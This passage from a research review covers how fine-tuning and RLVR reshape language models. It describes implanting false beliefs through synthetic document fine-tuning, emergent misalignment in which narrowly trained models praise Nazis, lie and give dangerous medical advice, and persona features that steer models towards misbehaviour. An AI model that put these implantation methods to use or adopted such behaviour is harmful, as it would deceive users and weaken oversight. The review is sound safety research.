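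Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the same fragility without a special role for pretraining. Supervised training raises the probability of the tokens in the new data and lowers that of the tokens the model currently predicts. They call the effect of the new data the driving force and the effect of the model's own predictions the rebound force. In the simplest case, the second is:

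rebound = −p₊c₊ + p₋c₋

Here p₊ is the probability of an aligned answer and p₋ is the probability of any other answer. The values c₊ and c₋ measure how concentrated each type of answer is on a few tokens. They equal 1 if the next token is always the same and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely.

Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time and always starts them with the same token, while its other answers start with any of ten tokens. The rebound is then −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89, a strong push away from alignment. If the aligned answers also start with any of ten tokens, the rebound is only −0.08. Varied alignment data should therefore make a model's behaviour more stable. In controlled experiments on safety training, the rebound depended on the variety of the data roughly as predicted.

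Unlike elasticity, this account predicts that the rebound works in both directions, so a strongly misaligned model should also be easy to change. It also predicts that alignment should leave a trace even after later training has reversed it. Huang and colleagues found that models learned aligned behaviour faster the second time, in experiments that included safety and sentiment. A pull towards pretraining alone would not explain this. Their theory also has limits, since it describes small training steps and assumes that the way training on one example affects others stays fairly stable.

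Pretrained abilities do not reliably survive fine-tuning either. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models forget much less if developers mix pretraining data into the new training. If the original data is unavailable, text generated by the model itself can be used instead. Mixing in either kind of text lets developers use a high learning rate without much forgetting, when they would otherwise need a low rate and many more steps. Any pull towards pretraining is too weak to protect these abilities without such measures.

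## Training a model to reason

Many recent language models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and programming. These reasoning models start from a pretrained base model. Developers train some of them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores only the final answer, and others by supervised fine-tuning on solutions that an existing reasoning model has written. Researchers call this second method distillation too, although the student learns from the teacher's text and not from its probabilities.

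The check in RLVR does not show the model how to solve a problem, so any method the model uses must come from its earlier training or its own trial and error. Researchers disagree about how much the trial and error adds.

### An existing direction that triggers backtracking

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write something like "Wait", and try another approach. This backtracking is one way to recover from a mistake. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on some tasks that need step-by-step computation, reasoning models recover from detected mistakes two to three times as often as ordinary chat models.

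Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking in a distilled model based on Llama-3.1-8B. The reasoning model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and another language model marked the places where it backtracked. The researchers then ran these solutions through both the reasoning model and its base model, and recorded the residual stream at layer 10. For each model they calculated:

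direction = average activity shortly before backtracking − average activity overall

"Shortly before" meant about 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. Steering means adding such a direction to a model's activity while it generates text.

Steering the reasoning model with the base model's direction increased backtracking about as much as steering it with its own direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. But neither direction made the base model backtrack. It seems that the base model already represented something present before a change of approach, and that fine-tuning connected this representation to changing approach.

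The direction does more than make the word "Wait" more probable. Directions taken from other kinds of reasoning step had much less effect, although random noise also produced some extra backtracking. The direction is only part of the mechanism, because it is often active when the model does not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it.

This is one of the closest parallels to neuronal recycling in a language model, since an old representation gained a new use. But nobody knows what the direction represents in the base model, so we can't tell how much its function changed. Ward and colleagues also studied only one reasoning model. Other base models may need less change, as some Qwen base models already check and revise their own work.

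### Steering a base model at chosen moments

If a base model already has the mechanisms for reasoning, activating them at the right moments should make it reason better. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models:

1. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, according to the model's activity. Checking an intermediate result is an example of the kind of step they were looking for.
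2. For each category, they trained a direction that made the base model's next token more like the reasoning model's.
3. The base model then solved new problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determined which direction to add.

They measured how much of the reasoning model's advantage this produced:

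recovery = (steered accuracy − base accuracy) ÷ (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1% by itself and 81.8% with steering. A version trained with RLVR scored 95.8%, so steering recovered about 60% of the gain from training. A distilled version of the same base model scored 97.5%, but steering towards it recovered only 15% of the gain. Across three mathematics tests, the average recovery was 76% for the four RLVR models and 11% for the four distilled ones. Recovery was about zero for the pair that Ward and colleagues studied, which is consistent with their failure to make that base model backtrack.

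In the RLVR pairs, steering affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In two of these pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gain, but choosing categories at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Adding random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms. The evidence about RLVR is good but incomplete. On the two harder tests, steering recovered only 49% to 60% of the gain in the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The reasoning model also had to process every step and select where to intervene. Detecting that a step has gone wrong is part of reasoning, so the reasoning model may have contributed more than timing.

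The conclusion about distillation is weaker, because low recovery could also mean that the researchers failed to find the right directions. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), a LoRA of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model 73% to 90% of the gain from full distillation. Such a restricted change seems more likely to redirect existing mechanisms than to create many new ones.

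### How few weights have to change

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually leaves most of a network's weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after several kinds of reinforcement and preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights did not change, compared with 6% to 15% in supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a supervised stage, 86% of the weights did not change.

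The changed weights were spread across nearly all the network's matrices. In two further experiments, training only these weights from the start produced almost the same model as training all of them. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that so little changes because the model learns from text close to what it would already write. But they counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, so some of those weights may have changed slightly.

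Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small a change could be and still work. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces each weight matrix W with:

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the main directions of W, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and many matrices can share these numbers.

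Training 13 of these numbers with RLVR raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of 13 numbers reached 83%. Elsewhere the paper gives the starting accuracy as 88%, which would make the gain much smaller, so the results on harder material are more useful. The average score on six mathematics tests was 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 numbers and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion weights. Training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from training all the weights.

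At 16 bits each, 13 numbers contain 208 bits, about as much as 26 characters of plain text. That is too little to store even one worked solution, so the model must already have been able to carry out the individual steps. But an instruction to combine known steps in a new way can be very short. These small updates are therefore better evidence against new components than against new combinations. How small an update can be may also depend on the model, since Llama models needed more trained numbers than Qwen models, which may have been pretrained on similar problems.

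### What a base model can solve in many attempts

A higher score after RLVR may mean that the model can solve new problems, or that it now usually solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%, so its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is about 99.4%. The problem would look far too hard for this model if it tried only once.

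Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training continued, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

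Both changes can happen at once. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and RLVR raises this to 90% for one and lowers it to zero for the other. The average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but the average pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 50%.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. To check for this, the researchers read the working behind rare successes. On a set of easier problems, the base model had solved 25 in fewer than 5% of attempts, and it had used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of them. On the AIME, this was true of five of the six problems they could judge clearly. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

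By contrast, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well ahead of its base model even at large k, which suggests that it had learned methods from its teacher. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' view that distillation adds more than RLVR does.

Two later papers offer explanations for the fall in pass@k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RLVR helps when a model's most common answer is right and does harm when the right answer is among the model's answers but less common. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall to overtraining. When the researchers trained only on problems the model failed to solve in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Training on problems with more successes could lower pass@256.

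A model whose pass@256 falls may therefore still have learned to solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve others. The overtraining study also found that some problems the base model had never solved became solvable during training. Part of this could be chance, because a problem with a success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256 even without training. The rise in pass@256 over the base model is better evidence of new learning, because it does not depend on selecting problems the base model had failed.

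The length of training may matter too. Liu and colleagues argued in their 2025 study, ProRL, that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling. According to the 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, ProRL found sustained gains on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but plateaus on others.

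### Learning by composition

A model that can perform two operations separately, such as reversing a string and doubling its last letter, may still be unable to apply one to the result of the other. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model individual string operations like these and then trained it on combinations with reinforcement learning. The model learned combinations it had not practised, including longer ones. The skill also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

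*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a less favourable result with arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system. In some problems, a small Qwen model had to find the result of a series of operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. Supervised training taught the model to work forwards through the operations, backwards from the end, or either way at random. It was then trained with RLVR on longer problems. The table shows accuracy on these problems before and after RLVR.

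| Methods taught before RLVR | Finding the result: before | After | Finding the starting number: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backwards only | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% |

RLVR taught the model to choose the right method for each type of problem and to use the backward method reliably on longer problems. A model that knew only one method did not discover the other through RLVR. If supervised training had included chains of two separate problems, RLVR extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without that training, RLVR did not teach the model to solve chains.

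Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. One possible reason is that the models had different amounts of experience combining operations before reinforcement learning, which is hard to measure in a model pretrained on a vast amount of text.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by creating all the pretraining data themselves. They pretrained a small transformer on an artificial language of replacement rules, such as "*ae* becomes *c*" and "*bc* becomes *a*". They then used RLVR to reward it for reducing a long string to a particular letter. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded the output limit of 256 tokens, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going straight from *bae* to *a*.

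At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each (32,768 in total), so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 10,000. After RLVR on easier levels, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. At first it mostly used single rules, but shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and were more common than single rules by about 12,500.

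The researchers compared RLVR with a method that only imitates the model's own successful solutions. Imitation improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, because it also copied the invalid steps that successful solutions can contain. RLVR also uses failed solutions, making a step less probable if it is more common in failed solutions to a problem than in successful ones.

The development of shortcuts also depended on pretraining. They became common only if the pretraining data contained sustained chains of reductions. A control model that had seen about as many reductions, but in shorter runs, developed far fewer shortcuts. Learning the individual rules was not enough preparation. Practice at applying them in sequence brought the model's existing skill closer to the new one, much as a sense of number is closer to arithmetic than object recognition is to reading.

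Abdulsalam and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters, to simplify logic circuits. Supervised training had taught it to remove one element at a time. After RLVR, given 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. Before RLVR, it had rarely solved such circuits even in 1,024 attempts. It also used a shortcut that RLVR had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

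This is the best evidence here that RLVR can build a procedure and not just select one. But the problems were hard because of the output limit, and with more space the original model might have solved some of them step by step. The experiments therefore show that RLVR created shorter procedures. They don't show that it enabled a kind of calculation the original model couldn't do.

Other studies suggest that composition succeeds with some structures and fails with others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. RLVR taught it to solve problems with more numbers than those in training and with calculation structures it had not seen. It learned shallow calculations with evenly divided work before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided structures remained difficult.

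In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems improved performance on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), training on separate mathematical skills produced strong gains on each skill, but none on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most cases. Training on combined problems therefore seems to be a better way to teach a model to combine skills than training on each skill separately.

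### Reliability, combinations and components

In late 2026, researchers largely agree that RLVR makes models more reliable at things they could already sometimes do. This does not require a new mechanism, just as the reinforcement stage in Tulu-3 strengthened an existing route for cue-following. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model through 13 stages of RLVR. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while probes that detect arithmetic errors in its working stayed about equally accurate. Another probe could tell early stages from late ones using the model's activity at the final answer, but hardly at all using its activity during the working.

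Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% in this model, a difference of only three problems out of 128. The first stage examined was 200 steps into training, so any earlier change in how the model represents errors could have gone unnoticed.

There is much less evidence that RLVR creates new components, meaning basic operations the model had no version of before. None of the experiments on composition shows this, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues say that perhaps the most important open question is how reinforcement learning might go beyond selecting and refining existing strategies. A teacher can supply missing components. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training with a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the base model's limit, then with reinforcement learning, raised both pass@1 and pass@256.

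The remaining dispute is therefore mainly about new combinations, and partly about what "new" means. A language model gives every text some probability above zero, so a base model would produce any solution given enough attempts. Whether RLVR adds a procedure or only makes it more reliable then depends on how many failed attempts count as inability. Yue and colleagues count a solution as already available if the base model produces it within a practical number of attempts, in some cases 1,024. By that standard, the shortcuts that solved Abdulsalam and colleagues' hardest problems were new, even though they combined existing rules.

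Some of the disagreement also comes from differences between experiments. The survey of large reasoning models says conflicting findings often reflect how well the base model already suits the task. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) still calls the debate ongoing and attributes the disagreement to primacy bias, a tendency to learn too much from early training. Most of the models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters or fewer and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The training of those newer models may have produced combinations that short experiments miss, but outsiders cannot check this without access to the base models and their pretraining data.

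## Teaching a model new facts and narrow habits

In Anderson's reading of the recycling hypothesis, a skill far from its precursor is harder to learn and more likely to disrupt the circuit's older functions. Facts are convenient for testing both ideas in a language model, because researchers can measure how reliably the model produces each fact before training it on that fact.

### Facts the model does not know

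Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's pretrained PaLM 2-S model short factual questions, such as who founded an organization or where a place is. They asked each question with ten different sets of examples, and each time recorded the model's top answer and 16 sampled answers. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, highly known if the top answer was always right, maybe known if it was sometimes right, and weakly known if only sampled answers were right.

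In fine-tuning, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on test questions about other facts peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown facts did no harm, since leaving them out made almost no difference. The harm came later, as the model learned them. A simple equation fitted the test accuracy, in per cent, well:

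accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known facts the model has learned, as a share of the whole training set, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half the training facts are known and half are unknown, a model that has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown facts too, it should score about 36.4%.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained a separate model on each category of fact. The table shows how well these models then answered test questions about other facts that the original model could reliably recall.

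| Facts used in training | Accuracy when training stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After long training, the damage was greater when the model had known the facts it was taught less well, as the recycling hypothesis would suggest. But this is a coarse test of distance. A known fact is already in the weights, so training only has to make it easier to retrieve. The comparison also doesn't show whether some unknown facts are easier to learn than others.

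Later work found the same side effect. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the model trained only on known facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on facts about new individuals quickly damaged the model's knowledge of the old ones, while it learned the new facts slowly. Mixing old facts into the training helped only partly.

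The old facts may still be in the weights, as they were in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, where they could displace correct ones. Adding a few known facts late in training reduced the errors.

### Which false facts take hold

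Teaching a model something that contradicts its pretraining is a harder test. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. For each claim, another language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, from a world in which the claim was true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning.

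The claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some were about events after the model's pretraining data ended, and some were about earlier events, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. Others were technical falsehoods, either subtle (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) or blatant (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

"Belief" here means that the model uses a claim in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. To test whether the model believed the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and had another model argue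 against the claim over four turns.

Models trained on documents usually used the claims and kept to them under pressure, except for some of the blatant ones. Models given only a persuasive prompt also used the claims but often gave them up when challenged. A method that edits individual facts in the weights did poorly throughout. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a compromise, training models to accept facts stated in their prompts. This worked better than prompting alone, but the beliefs were less resistant to argument than those from document training.

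The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. At least for this claim, training must therefore have masked the old knowledge without removing it.

Slocum and colleagues also used linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones on unrelated subjects. These probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false facts and trained probes to find the false ones, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed all those about events after the model's cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. They may have detected traces of the synthetic documents' style rather than disbelief, because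 those documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

The researchers measured a claim's plausibility by the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This probability explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of success across the 24 claims. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and adding more documents helped most with the blatant claims. With the amount of training held constant, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 hardly affected the more plausible claims, but it reduced belief in one blatant claim from 80% to 50%.

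This is better evidence that distance matters than the comparison of known and unknown facts was, because plausibility varies by degrees. But part of the correlation arises because a model that already leans towards a claim starts with a higher score, and the original model scored high on the events after its cutoff. An implausible claim also contradicts more of what the model has learned. It may be hard to teach because of that conflict rather than because the model has nothing to build on, and the recycling hypothesis is about the second cause.

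### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws that the assistant did not mention. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

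The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The rate was 4.7% in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated that experiment and found that 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned.

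Betley's team also ran two controls. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. This suggested that the implied intention mattered more than the code itself. Other results now make the teaching control less convincing. Dubiński and colleagues found substantial misalignment in GPT-4.1 after the same training when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. In Nadaf's experiments with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the teaching version led to misaligned answers at least as often (4.5% to 8.0%) as the ordinary insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%).

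#### A character that already existed

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code, while correct advice did not. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation down into a few directions from a large set, here 2.1 million. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to a recognizable kind of content.

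The researchers measured which features became more active after the harmful training, then steered the model with each of the top 1,000. The most effective feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text and on prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other effective features concerned sarcasm.

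Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that training it on bad advice amplifies a malicious or sarcastic one, along with that character's other traits, because being more like that character makes the bad advice more probable. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, although its only signal was a score for each answer. This suggests the model could draw on an existing representation of the character without needing examples to learn it from.

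In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice raised the rate of misaligned answers to between 17% and 35%, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields. Steering with a single feature raised the rate to 62% in Gemma 3 27B, while random features had almost no effect.

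Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the text that most activated these features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents mostly made the models incoherent. But when Gemma 3 was fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the documents, up to 10.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. They suggest that the training may link a character from pretraining to the assistant's role. It is unclear whether the pairs caused misalignment because of their format or because a model had written them.

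Nadaf tested whether the existing representation is necessary. Before any harmful training, he had the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model process the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious, and extracted a few directions from the difference in activity. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the extracted directions to the original model produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%.

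However, the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the blocking may have stopped the model from playing any bad character instead of stopping a narrow habit from spreading. These three studies also steered models that had already had chat training. The claim that the character dates from pretraining is an inference, based mainly on the kind of text that activates the features.

#### Disagreement about the explanation

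*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to the erosion of safety training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues produced the effect just as easily by supervised fine-tuning of a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. The effect also doesn't seem to depend mainly on what a model has read about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed how the pretraining text portrayed AI systems, and all four models still became broadly misaligned after narrow harmful training.

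Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general evil character. They used the model's activity before it was trained on harmful data to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from that data. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (the average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73). Models that were simply told to act evil did not consistently show this pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity before the narrow training, even in the purely pretrained model, could predict which questions would later get misaligned answers.

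Li and colleagues' figure is somewhat inflated because they averaged over groups of prompts and reported the best layer for each model. In three of their four datasets, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a malicious answer. Their other evidence is stronger. Misalignment fell by half on average when they rewrote training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing its content. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Evidently, the two kinds of training had not activated one shared "evil" direction.

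A model can have a character representation and still show an effect of distance if fine-tuning links the character to particular contexts. Dubiński and colleagues have good evidence for such links. When they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 22% of answers were misaligned with 20% insecure code in the data, and 25% were misaligned with 90%.

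This also affects the evidence on reversing the training. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1% with only 35 training steps on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on up to 10,000 helpful examples after the insecure code, but this only masked the misbehaviour, and cues related to code still brought it back. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the apparently rapid recovery was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers.

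The disagreement also comes partly from how misbehaviour is measured. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways, so some of the competing explanations may be about different effects. Domingues and colleagues still call the cause contested, partly because each explanation is based on a different combination of data, models and training methods.

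### Readable traces of narrow training

Narrow training can also make a model bring up the training topic in response to unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on claims about an ALS drug could mention the drug when asked about careers in health policy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that such training affects a model's internal activity even on unrelated text.

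They ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and calculated, for each of the first five tokens:

trace = average activity after fine-tuning − average activity before

They then translated the trace into words and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. In a model trained on false baking advice, the trace translated into words such as "culinary", and steering with it made the model write recipes in response to unrelated requests. The study covered 33 narrowly trained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including models with implanted facts and models with emergent misalignment.

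An AI agent that saw these results and could ask five questions identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. Without the traces, an agent that could ask 50 questions identified it in 39%. The trace was still readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its chat training, although the difference between the two models then also included the effects of chat training.

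Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the activity along the trace with the original model's activity. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested and better on ordinary text in two of them. The third model's internal activity had changed so much that the result on ordinary text was hard to interpret.

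Mixing in ordinary web text weakened the trace. One web document for every ten training documents made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agent usually failed. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. But mixing does not remove all evidence of the training. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the two models' output probabilities, found more relevant words than the earlier method at every ratio tested, including two web documents for each training document. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that mixing in chat data only partly removed the traces and made the models' written reasoning less natural.

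Safety researchers often use narrowly trained models as stand-ins for models that acquired a bad trait in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, so a tool that easily finds the hidden subject of a model's narrow training may fail on a model trained in the ordinary way. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models given the same few quirks by several training methods and found that the method strongly affected how easy the quirks were to interpret.

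Experiments on narrowly trained models are therefore better evidence of what the model contained before the training than of how ordinary fine-tuning would change it. The toxic persona feature could steer GPT-4o before any harmful training, so the trace left by that training cannot explain the steering. The feature also separated misaligned models from aligned ones, but this is less likely to carry over to broad training, which changes many other things at once.

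## How the cases compare and what recycling predicts for fine-tuning

Neuronal recycling predicts that a cultural skill will use much the same brain area in everyone, take forms that suit the older circuit, be harder to learn the more it differs from what that circuit already does, and slightly impair the older function. The network experiments best support the prediction about learning difficulty. The other three hold only in part, and researchers have to decide what each would mean for a network before they can test it.

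| Prediction for brains | Counterpart in networks | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Same place in everyone | Separate fine-tuning runs use the same components | Largely holds for cue-following, but those runs shared one pretrained model, which is like teaching the same brain twice. |
| Forms that suit the circuit | The new behaviour keeps the precursor's limits | Partly holds. A model that knew one way to solve a number problem did not find the other through reinforcement learning. |
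| Harder with distance | More training when the pretrained model has less to build on | Holds fairly well. Plausible false facts took hold more easily than absurd ones, although absurd ones also contradict more of what the model knows. |
| Small losses in the older function | Old abilities get slightly worse | Holds when training includes the old task. Otherwise the output can change drastically while much of the mechanism survives. |

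Differences between schooling and fine-tuning help to explain why the match is uneven.

### Pretraining has usually covered the new behaviour

The visual cortex evolved before writing existed, whereas pretraining text contains conversations, refusals, worked solutions, insults and people who give way to a confident questioner. A model that developers fine-tune to answer politely or show its working has already processed many examples of both.

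Much fine-tuning is therefore more like arithmetic, which extends a circuit that already represents quantity, than like reading. For example, if a model already follows misleading cues in plain text, fine-tuning only has to extend that behavior to chat. Such training should be quick and do little damage, but its success is poor evidence that a network could put an old circuit to an unrelated use.

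The image-recognition network that learned words is closer to a child learning to read. Learning new facts falls somewhere in between. A model learning a random birthday has never seen that date with that name, but it has processed many sentences about other people's birthdays.

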